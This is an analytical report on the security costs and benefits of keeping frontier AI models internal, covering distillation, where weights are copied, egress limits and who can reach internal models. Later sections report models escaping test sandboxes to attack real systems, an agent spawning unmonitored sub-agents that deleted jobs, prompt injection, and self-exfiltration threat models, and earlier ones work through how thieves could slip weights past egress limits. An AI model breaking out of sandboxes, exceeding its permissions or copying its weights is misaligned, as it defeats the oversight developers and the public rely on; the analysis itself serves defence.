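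Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut distillers' data collection by 90 to 99%. EconoTimes reports that this refers to reasoning tokens taken through Anthropic's own platform. The figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, which customers must still receive, or transcripts that rivals had already stored. Even if a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 99% of its exchanges, it would still collect 1.5 million, or 150 times the number in Anthropic's definition.

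These defenses cost money and inconvenience honest customers. According to 许, Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. Its classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and customers may have to pay for the blocked ones. O'Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning because it often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

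The US agencies also suggested that providers defend against distillation by subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic had already announced a similar plan in June, to slow certain AI research by making hidden changes to some of Claude's answers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, criticized the plan, and Anthropic dropped it after widespread protest from researchers.

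Safeguards on one model can also send distillers to older models or to another company's models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model. A developer that sells several models therefore has to protect the older ones too.

### The student's own weights

Stolen weights give a thief more than a customer can get through the API. The thief can read the student's full reasoning and every probability it assigns, which makes the other two distillation methods possible. No classifier blocks the thief's requests. The commentary on the August report notes that theft becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to extract abilities through the API.

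The student's weights are worth stealing only if they offer something the thief can't download for free. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best downloadable models an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January 2026. Stealing a frontier model would therefore give a thief about four months' head start before open models caught up. If the served student is more than four months behind the frontier, the thief may be able to download something just as good.

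A thief who has little hardware and wants to use the model immediately might prefer the student to the teacher. At one byte per weight, the 50-billion-parameter student in the earlier cost example takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on one 141-gigabyte GPU. Its 500-billion-parameter teacher needs at least four. The smaller file would also take less time to copy out of the developer's network. A state or a large company could easily run the teacher, and would get the abilities that the student failed to learn.

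A thief could train either model further, for example to remove its refusals or, through reinforcement learning, to make it better at finding software flaws. Training the student would take less compute, but its size would limit how far it could improve. A thief with the teacher would start from a stronger model and could also distill new students of any size, possibly including the model the developer serves next.

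Published measurements allow a rough estimate, in months, of how much of a company's lead a thief would gain by stealing its served model. In late 2026, the leading internal models were about two months ahead of the best models on sale. A thief who took the best served model would be about four months ahead of the open models, and one who took the internal model would be about six months ahead. By this estimate, stealing the served model would give a thief two thirds of the lead that stealing the internal model would. The estimate combines a measurement from May with others from November and December, and it assumes that the served model is as capable as the best models on sale. If the company serves only a much smaller student, a thief would gain less of the lead from it, and keeping the teacher off serving machines would protect more.

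### Copying a model that nobody outside can query

A rival can't train on a model's answers if no outsider can query it. Consistent with this, Anthropic had by September seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. This is limited evidence, because Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 and was open to everyone. Zhipu could target Fable 5 instead, and it would have received the same model's answers in subjects the filters didn't cover.

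Access restrictions can also fail. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They didn't get the weights, but anyone with that access could have saved the model's answers.

A rival can still acquire some of an internal teacher's abilities by distilling the served student, though some of the teacher's advantage is lost at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the student gains 80% of the teacher's advantage over an untaught model, and the rival's model gains 80% of what the student learned. The rival then has 64% of the teacher's advantage. The real percentages would differ from skill to skill. The rival can't acquire a skill this way if the student never learned it, but it may pick up abilities it didn't ask about. In Anthropic's research, distillation from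 a leading model helped students gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the transcripts contained little on those subjects.

Chen and Zhang cite a letter, seen by Reuters, in which the company claimed that distillation speeds up China's progress toward the abilities of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's unreleased model. Alibaba's campaign had targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which anyone could buy. The letter supports the idea that a rival can train on public models to get closer to a restricted one. It isn't an example of a teacher's abilities passing through its student, because Anthropic hasn't said that either Opus model learned from Mythos Preview.

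Published results also help rivals, even when they contain no training data. Epoch AI compares this to the first four-minute mile, which showed other runners it was possible. When a company reports that an unreleased model has proved a famous theorem, its competitors learn that more investment in mathematical reasoning is likely to produce results. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. A rival still needs time to find the right method and then perhaps three months for a new training run.

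### How long the lead lasts

The delay before open models catch up varies by subject and measurement date. The first four rows below come from Epoch AI, and the last two compare public models with internal ones.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models behind closed ones at furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
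| Open models behind closed ones in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Models on sale behind internal ones, late 2026 | About 2 months |
| First public model of Mythos Preview's class, after internal use began | 15 weeks |

The long lag of open models in cybersecurity is doubtful evidence that withholding works, even though developers filter and restrict that subject more than most. Open models are about as far behind at interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, an ability nobody restricts. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI places GLM 5.3, Zhipu's open model, at the level closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier, before the restricted Mythos 5 came out. This contradicts an opinion in the commentary on the August report that GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5. A model that far behind can still do harm. GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks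 before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

Benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. In an April memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lambert likewise thinks Chinese developers seem somewhat closer than they are because of how they approach benchmarks.

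How much time a developer gains by delaying release depends on how rivals catch up. If rivals need a model's outputs to start, a fifteen-week delay postpones the open equivalent by fifteen weeks. With the four-month lag of early 2026, open models would reach the same level about seven and a half months after the developer first used the model internally. If rivals advance mainly through their own research and computing power, they can keep progressing during the delay, so the developer gains much less. Epoch AI considers computing power the most important factor, which suggests the gain is less than the full fifteen weeks.

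The same reasoning applies to a teacher model that the developer never releases. If the teacher were two months ahead of the public frontier and open models kept improving at the frontier's pace, they would match it after about six months, even if nobody copied it. Other leading companies could match it sooner because they have far more computing power than most developers of open models. A developer that expects secrecy to protect an ability for several years would need a much larger lead than any published measurement shows.

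## Where the internal weights are held and copied

Developers withhold a model partly to keep its weights in few places. But a model that no customer can use may still exist in dozens or hundreds of complete copies, some on machines that other companies operate.

### Copies made during a model's internal life

A model's first copies are checkpoints, saved states that let engineers resume training after a hardware failure. A checkpoint contains the full weights and usually several more numbers per weight that the training program needs to continue. Suppose a teacher model has 1 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes. A full checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight would take up 14 terabytes, but a thief who only wanted to run the model would need just the 2 terabytes of weights. A run that saves its state every three hours for 60 days writes 480 checkpoints. The developer overwrites most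 of them but keeps some in case training goes wrong or researchers want to compare versions. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model.

The developer also needs backups, since losing the only copy would waste everything spent on training. At least one backup should be at a different site, in case of fire or storage failure. Backups don't have to answer requests, so the developer can encrypt them, keep them offline and store the keys elsewhere. The main danger is that staff forget about the backups and protect them less well than the copies in use.

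Reinforcement learning creates many more running copies. One set of machines updates the weights while others use the current version to generate attempts at the practice tasks. After every update, or every few updates, the training machines send the new weights to all the others. If 5,000 GPUs generate attempts in groups of 96, the size of the DeepSeek installation that LMSYS documented, 52 groups each hold a complete copy. The number of copies stays at 52 because new weights overwrite the old ones, but the network has to deliver a new copy to every group each time. Sending a 2-terabyte copy to one group every ten minutes takes about 27 gigabits per second.

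Safety testers who only send prompts can share a running copy of the model with other staff. Researchers who study its internal activity need more direct access. A helpful-only version may be a separate full set of weights. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they use their computing power. It counts evaluations, coding agents and reinforcement learning attempts as internal inference, because all of them run a model for the company's own purposes.

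After training, the model can generate data for student models and help staff with their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Their use of these agents was growing faster than other OpenAI teams' use. A developer that runs the model on several kinds of chips may have to convert the weights for each kind and store the converted files.

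| Source of copies | Form | Effect of never releasing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Many saved versions on disk | None |
| Backups | A few stored copies | The developer can delete them sooner |
| Reinforcement learning | One running copy per group of machines, often replaced | None, unless the developer keeps training the model for internal work |
| Safety testing | Shared running copies and some altered versions | Fewer if the developer skips tests tied to release |
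| Data generation for students | Running copies, for as long as students need data | More, because the public product depends on this data |
| Staff and agents | Running copies at all hours | More as internal use expands, with no public service to share machines with |
| Public service | Running copies in many data centers | None are made |
| Cloud companies' own services | Copies on machines the cloud company runs | None are made |

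Keeping a model internal can avoid making many copies of its weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use some of their own machines to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI estimated that this might take up to 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, compared with 20% to 30% for everything Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used themselves. The developer can also delete an unreleased model as soon as a better one is ready, because no customer has built a product on it.

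Data generation and staff use can offset part of this benefit. To keep the number of copies low, a developer has to limit how many machines run the teacher or have staff use the served model for routine work.

### How developers divide their computing

The number of running copies depends on how much computing the developer uses for inference with the model, and Anthropic has published more about this than most developers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers.

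The customers' share seems to have been larger in 2025, at about 40%. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. It calculated the inference figure from a reported profit margin and projected revenue, so the apparent increase in the customers' share may partly reflect the different methods.

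Research computing also covers training runs and experiments on small models, so a large research share doesn't mean that most of the machines run the strongest model. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a closer measure, a snapshot of how the company allocates computing. For July 13–20, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% may include experiments that agents launched as well as the computing that ran the agents, so it isn't a direct measure of internal inference.

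These figures can still roughly illustrate how many copies internal use might need. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If two thirds went to research and development, and 12% of that to AI-driven work, that work cost about $450 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would rent about 100,000 GPUs for the quarter. If only a tenth of them ran the strongest internal model, with one copy per group of 96 GPUs, more than 100 copies would be running. By the same arithmetic, a third of the computing bill would pay for about 4,400 groups serving customers, spread over all the models on sale. Internal use would need far fewer machines than public service, but the weights would still be in many places.

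Figures for other developers are scarce. Dean and Larsen give only an invented example, in which a company uses 21% of its computing to serve customers, 64% for research that improves its models, 4% for other research, and 4% for misuse monitors, with 7% idle. Their research categories combine internal inference with other work, so a company that published these percentages would not reveal how widely it runs its best model.

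The workload records behind such a disclosure would be more useful. Dean and Larsen want companies to record the user, model, chip type and run time of each internal inference job. Those records could show how many machines ran a particular model, but they would need an extra entry to show where. They would also miss backups and old checkpoints, which take up storage but no GPU time, so those copies have to be counted from the storage systems. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, which may be true of running copies.

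### Whose machines hold an internal model

A company can hold an internal model outside its own premises. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns, because some developers rent most of their computing from cloud companies.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as Anthropic's main computing suppliers, along with SpaceX, which agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Anthropic warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers are also competitors and may learn about its business from the work it runs with them. The company is now arranging its own data centers under the name Anthropic Direct, which will put more of its machines in buildings set aside for it. Partners will secure the buildings and power, manage the sites, and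 lease the computing to Anthropic.

Anthropic also moves work between suppliers. In the interview *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, its chief financial officer said the company uses its different chips "fungibly" for developing models, for internal work and for customers. Forlini describes the software behind this, which assigns each job to a suitable chip at one of the cloud companies. This doesn't show that Anthropic runs its strongest model at every supplier. The company could confine that model to one supplier, but it would lose some of the flexibility it spent years building.

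A remark in May 2026 seemed to show that OpenAI had put internal models on a supplier's hardware. According to Latent Space's *Cerebras' $60B IPO* (2026), Bob Komin, chief financial officer of the chipmaker Cerebras, was speaking to CNBC's Deirdre Bosa the week Cerebras went public. Zephyr (2026) reposted the remark as "We're serving trillion parameter models that are internal for OpenAI today." Komin named GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

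Zephyr took this to mean that OpenAI was using the models on Cerebras hardware to speed up its own research and product development. Komin may instead have meant that the models belong to OpenAI, unlike the open models that Cerebras also serves, such as Kimi K2.6. Komin was responding to the idea that Cerebras can handle only small models, and either meaning would work as a reply. People outside OpenAI were already comparing GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos, so Komin probably wasn't revealing an unreleased model.

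It is also unclear who runs these machines. In January, Cerebras (2026) announced it would deploy 750 megawatts of its systems to serve OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI planned to add the capacity to its inference systems in phases. After the share sale, a Cerebras executive told VentureBeat the company would fill more data halls with its own systems to expand its cloud service. OpenAI's models may run in those halls, but neither company's announcement makes this clear. Komin's remark is fair evidence that OpenAI puts trillion-parameter models on a specialist supplier's hardware, but weak evidence that these include models it withholds from the public.

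### How long it takes to copy a model out

Large files take time to move, and a developer can use this to protect them. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a network in a given time, sets the shortest time in which a thief could send out the weights:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ limit in bits per second

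The example below is illustrative. It uses the 2-terabyte teacher and a 200-gigabyte student, and assumes that the thief can use the whole connection.

| Stolen file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 32 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 5.8 days | 18.5 days |
| Student, 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 14 hours | 1.9 days |

Over a 1 gigabit per second connection, a thief could copy the teacher's weights overnight. Limiting the connection to 10 megabits per second would make the copying take more than two weeks, giving security staff time to notice and cut it off. The limit protects the student less well because its weights can be copied in a tenth of the time.

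A tight limit on outbound data is practical because text is compact. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so a service that writes a million tokens a second sends out only 32 megabits per second. A developer can therefore protect a model this way while still serving it to the public.

In practice the service may need a higher limit. If the software wraps each token in 100 bytes of formatting, a million tokens a second take 832 megabits a second. The developer can avoid this by adding the formatting on separate machines that don't hold the weights. Images are harder to accommodate, since a 1-megabyte image takes as much capacity as 250,000 unformatted tokens.

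Limits on outgoing data also protect a model less when the service is large. Google's API traffic of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute would come to about 17 gigabits per second if every token were output, enough to carry the 2-terabyte teacher in 16 minutes. A provider of that size has to divide its service into many clusters, each with its own limit. A thief who got into ten clusters with limits of 32 megabits per second could copy a different tenth of the teacher from each and have all of it in 14 hours. Withholding a model helps even if every serving cluster has a tight limit, because a thief then has fewer clusters to copy from at the same time.

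### Where the limit fails

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Rounding each of the teacher's weights from two bytes to half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which cuts the transfer time at 10 megabits per second from 18.5 days to 4.6 days. Rounding may reduce the model's quality, and the thief needs enough access inside the network to do it. A thief who already has an earlier checkpoint may need to take only the changes since then. The developer should therefore base the limit on the size of the smallest useful version of the model, not the size of the files it normally stores.

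The thief can also spread the theft over months. At a steady million tokens a second, a service sends out about 10.4 terabytes of text in 30 days, five times the size of the teacher. A monthly quota big enough for the customers is then big enough for the thief as well. If the thief used only 1% of a 32-megabit connection, perhaps by hiding data in answers to an accomplice's requests, the theft would take:

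- 19 months for the full teacher
- nearly five months for the compressed teacher
- about two months for the full student.

Stolen weights lose value over time, so a slow thief gains less. By the earlier estimate, open models would match a leading internal model after about six months. The full teacher would be obsolete long before the thief finished copying it, and the compressed teacher would have about a month of its lead left. A limit on copying speed works best for a model that the developer replaces often, provided that the thief can't continue copying from an archived version.

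A network limit doesn't stop someone from physically removing the weights. A pocket-sized drive can hold the whole teacher model. Data centers also routinely replace failed drives, so the developer has to encrypt the stored weights and keep track of discarded hardware. Who could get close enough to take a drive depends partly on the companies that operate the sites.

Research clusters are the hardest place to apply a tight bandwidth limit, because they have to move large files. At 10 megabits per second, sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another site would take more than four months. If one site trained a model by reinforcement learning while another generated the attempts, the link between them would need the 27 gigabits per second calculated earlier, about 2,700 times the limit. The developer can set up fast links between its own sites and apply the limit only at the outer boundary. But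 the weights are then only as safe as the weakest site inside that boundary, and a thief may be able to disguise a theft as a routine transfer.

### Separating research from customer service

A developer can train and use the teacher on one cluster and serve the student from another. Someone who breaks into the serving cluster through a flaw in the customer-facing software can then steal the student but not the teacher. The serving cluster rarely has to send out anything except answers, and new weights only need to come in, so the developer can make the weight transfer one-way and set an alarm for any large outgoing file.

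Separation protects the research cluster less, but a developer can improve that protection by dividing internal work according to whether it needs the weights. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to read all its weights. Staff, coding agents and most safety testers need only text, so the developer can run the teacher for them in a third cluster, under the same kind of limit as a public service. Training, reinforcement learning and some research on the model's internal workings have to stay in the research cluster, which moves large files. The third cluster could hold most of the running copies, leaving fewer in the research cluster, where a tight limit isn't practical.

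The distillation method affects whether a limit on outgoing data can protect the teacher's weights. A teacher that writes answers for its students sends out about 4 bytes per token. One that scores a student's attempts sends about as much, since it returns a single number for each token. Matching probabilities requires far more data, about 750 bytes per position for the 128 most likely tokens, based on storage figures from Busbridge and colleagues. At a million tokens per second, that is 6 gigabits per second, and a thief sending data at that rate could copy the teacher's weights in 44 minutes. A developer that uses this method has to slow the transfer, keep the student's training inside the boundary, or accept a loose limit on outgoing data.

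Separation also costs money, because the developer can't move machines freely between uses. If customers keep 100,000 GPUs busy for twelve hours a day and 50,000 for the other twelve, researchers sharing the same pool could use the spare machines for 600,000 GPU-hours a day, worth $1.2 million at $2 each. The developer can recover much of this by restricting only where the teacher's weights may go and lending idle serving machines to experiments that don't involve those weights, such as training small models.

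Some attacks would succeed despite the separation. The developer trains the student on the research side, so a thief who gets in there can take both models. Someone who controls the software that assigns work to all the clusters, or an administrator account that works on both sides, may be able to load the teacher onto a serving machine. If one cloud company operates both clusters, its staff may have a way into each. A developer that claims to have separated its clusters should be able to show that no single account, program or supplier can move the teacher's weights from one to the other.

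## Who and what can reach the internal model

Employees, contractors and automated agents can access a model that the public can't, and some of them use it without the safeguards that would apply to customers. Most of these risks exist whether or not a company withholds its best model, but withholding it can increase some of them.

Being able to use a model is different from being able to copy its weights. A user sends the model requests, which the developer can filter, log and cut off. The user may get dangerous help this way without getting any closer to the weights. Anyone who can read the files that store the weights, or the memory of a machine that runs the model, can take a permanent copy.

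### The contractors who used Mythos Preview

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that data-labeling contractors had obtained a key to its models. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a platform that collects human feedback for training. According to The Next Web, this access remained open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them.

The model ran without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights, saw no customer data and did not get into the company's core networks. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that they came in through the vendor's environment rather than the customer API.

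Anthropic responded quickly, in ninety minutes, but the several weeks before that matter more to an intruder. The company learned of the access from an outsider, so the incident is poor evidence that it would have noticed a quieter user.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low. Mowshowitz agrees and worries more that someone could have used the access for distillation. Two weeks would have been long enough, because a program that sent one request every two minutes would have collected 10,080 answers, slightly more than the 10,000 in Anthropic's working definition of a distillation attack. Nothing published suggests that the contractors did this.

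### One event, reported twice

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and a person familiar with the matter said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026) reports that the group got in with help from a contractor's employee and used accounts and API keys belonging to authorized contractors.

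The press and the August risk report almost certainly describe the same breach. Both accounts involve Mythos Preview, a contractor's environment and an API key. April 7 to April 21 is exactly two weeks, the same period as in the risk report, and a reporter's questions could have been the outside tip. The risk report covers February to July, so if these were separate breaches, Anthropic would have described an obscure one in detail and left out the widely reported one.

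No published source explicitly connects the two accounts, and they differ on some points. The risk report gives a software flaw as the cause and mentions only contractors, while Bloomberg described shared credentials and a wider group. Both could be accurate if contractors obtained the key through the flaw and then shared it with other forum members. In that case, some of the people using Mythos Preview had not been vetted by anyone.

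The group broke in through a platform that helps produce training data, not through one of the partners chosen for Mythos Preview's restricted release. A developer that never releases a model may still need such a platform to train it, so keeping the model internal would not necessarily have closed this route.

### Fifty thousand people with permission

A larger problem on the same platforms involved people who were allowed to use the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic later acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

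The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of which requests the classifiers would have flagged. To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in those eleven months. The model rated 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

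These figures cover all traffic on the platforms, so they don't show how many contractors used unreleased models. Still, they illustrate how an exemption made for staff can spread to tens of thousands of outsiders. When a developer describes a model as internal, it should say whether contractors can use it and under which safeguards. Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

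### The Cathedral intrusion and the OpenAI arrest

In October 2026, outsiders got into Anthropic's business systems but did not reach a model. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the security startup Cathedral had its AI agents look for a way in, and they found one in under 12 hours. Cathedral claims the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

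The agents reached information in sales, human resources and IT systems, including salary details, meeting notes and Slack messages. Anthropic said the agents did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the company also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access that day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty program, which pays researchers who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

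The same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and 凤凰网 reported in November that the engineer pleaded not guilty. A recording device can pick up plans and secrets about methods, but it can't copy a file of several terabytes. The case is still relevant to the security of the weights because the accused engineer already had access to the building.

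Neither case involved the theft of weights or unauthorized use of a model, but both could have helped someone prepare to steal weights. Internal messages can show who works on the clusters that hold the weights, and salary records can help a thief judge whom to bribe. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, reports a similar breach in 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. These attacks would be just as useful against a model on sale as against an internal one.

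The people best placed to copy weights are those who already have permission to read them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. The effort reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is always active instead of granted for a particular task. The post doesn't give the number of accounts before or after the change.

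### Why internal versions lack safeguards

To guard against misuse of a public model, developers normally train it to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers that check requests and answers. The refusal training happens mostly in the later stages, so earlier checkpoints may not refuse much. Because the classifiers are separate programs, the developer has to connect them to every route people can use to reach the model.

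Developers also remove protections on purpose. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is useless if the model declines to try, because a thief could later train the refusals away. Testers therefore use a helpful-only version, or run the ordinary version with its classifiers turned off. attacksurfaceai lists several kinds of internal versions that may be more dangerous than the public one:

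| Internal version | Why a developer makes it | What makes it more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure model | To do AI research, monitor other models or detect anomalies | Permissions inside the company |
| Helpful-only model | To measure abilities and do safety research | It doesn't refuse harmful requests |
| Model organism | To study a fault, such as cheating, by training it into a model | The fault itself |
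| Specialized or permissive model | To help vetted experts, or to find out how dangerous a model could become with more training | Extra skill or fewer refusals in a sensitive field |

The danger depends on whether an unauthorized person can only use an internal model or can also copy its weights. A helpful-only version's missing refusals matter most when the person can only use it. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview couldn't retrain it, so the only protections they faced were the ones Anthropic had left on. A thief who has the weights can remove refusals, so a helpful-only version saves that thief some work but offers little else. An infrastructure model's permissions belong to the account it runs under, so someone who takes control of the running model gets them, but a thief who only copies the weights doesn't.

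Some of these versions may never go through full safety testing, for example when a small team adapts a public model for a few weeks of research and then discards it.

### Agents with privileges

Developers give their strongest models extensive access because the models are useful for internal work. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for coding, data generation and other agentic tasks. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the company's production code. Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so it could check a draft of the risk report for omissions.

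A coding agent has to read and change files, run programs and start jobs on shared machines. For some research work it also needs access to weights, at least indirectly. For example, an agent asked to compare two checkpoints must be able to start a program that loads both. The developer can let the agent request that job without letting it read the weight files, but this takes extra engineering, and researchers in a hurry may prefer to give the agent their own permissions.

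If an agent has such permissions, someone who can only influence what the model does could end up with a copy of its weights. An employee who isn't allowed to read the weights might get the agent to do it. An outsider might hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection.

Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that outsiders could hijack its internal agents to get help with biological weapons. One argument in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* is that many people would want a dependable way to hijack agents, since it would give them free computing for ordinary tasks, yet nobody is known to have built one on a significant scale. This argument is reasonable for misuse that requires repeated access over weeks, but less convincing for theft of the model's weights, because a thief might need to hijack a well-placed agent only once.

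An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, so staff learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The published accounts don't establish whether the agents could have read any weights.

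Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked those agents. At the end of August it reported that its monitoring covered most other forms of internal agent use. That would still leave some agents unmonitored, and a copied file is harder to notice than a deleted job because the original stays in place.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had attacked another company during a test. According to Anthropic's summary of the disclosure, the models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models.

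The disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

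Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which deliberately gave models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, or about 8%, models took unauthorized actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. The gap between the two rates shows how much they depend on the task and setup, so neither predicts how often an internal agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

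None of these incidents required a model to copy its own weights. In a typical test, the weights stay on an inference server, and the model sends commands to a separate machine that serves as the test environment. Anthropic's guidance for outside testers recommends that the environment have no external connection except to the model's API. A model that breaks out of the environment can act on other machines, but its weights are still on the developer's server. The developer can stop it by ending the run, although this doesn't repair any damage.

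A decision to withhold the models did not cause the incidents either. Every model is unreleased when its developer first tests it, and Mythos 5 was already available to chosen partners. Withholding a model would add to this exposure only if the developer tested and used it for longer, or gave it riskier work, than it would have after releasing it.

### The two pathways that involve weights

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) introduced the company's standard list of eight pathways by which a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do catastrophic harm from inside an organization. Six of them involve corrupting something other people rely on: safety research in general, particular safety research projects, computer code, the training data of later models, the work of other AI developers, and government decisions.

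The other two concern the weights:

- **Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation.** The model copies its weights to computers outside the company and runs there without supervision.
- **Persistent rogue internal deployment.** A copy of the model keeps running on the company's own machines without permission or monitoring.

Self-exfiltration is much harder than breaking out of a test. The model would have to reach the machines that store or run its weights, read the files, get several terabytes past any egress limit, and find enough hardware elsewhere to run them. A rogue internal deployment would skip the last two steps and avoid egress limits, because the weights would stay on the network and run on hardware already there. It would still need machines that other people want to use, and the developer could shut it down once someone found it.

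Anthropic argues that it would probably catch and stop either of these. Its general argument is partly that a model would need many attempts, and that monitoring would detect at least one. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, especially about future models, and points out that Anthropic discovered its July incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The objection is therefore strong where there was little monitoring, but weaker for the coding tools that Anthropic monitors closely.

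In its August report, Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the cybersecurity incidents. The rating covers both the models Anthropic sells and Model 2, which it doesn't plan to release.

### Which exposures come from staying internal

Each exposure in this table can let someone use a model, copy its weights, or both. An entry under "every model" applies even if the developer releases the model the day it finishes training, because people and machines have to handle it before then.

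| Exposure | What someone could gain | Every model | Public service | Staying internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and automated accounts that can read weights | A copy | Present | | |
| Intruders in training and research systems | A copy | Present | | |
| Contractors and outside testers | Use | Present | | |
| Unauthorized actions by the model | Use of other systems, possibly a copy | Present | | |
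| Weights on public serving machines | A copy | | Added | |
| Misuse by customers | Use | | Added | |
| Rivals training on the model's answers | Some of its abilities | | Added | |
| Higher value to thieves | A copy | | | Enlarged |
| Missing safeguards | Use | Present | | Enlarged |
| Privileged access | Use, possibly a copy | Present | | Enlarged |
| Less outside scrutiny | More time before anyone finds a fault | Present before release | | Enlarged |

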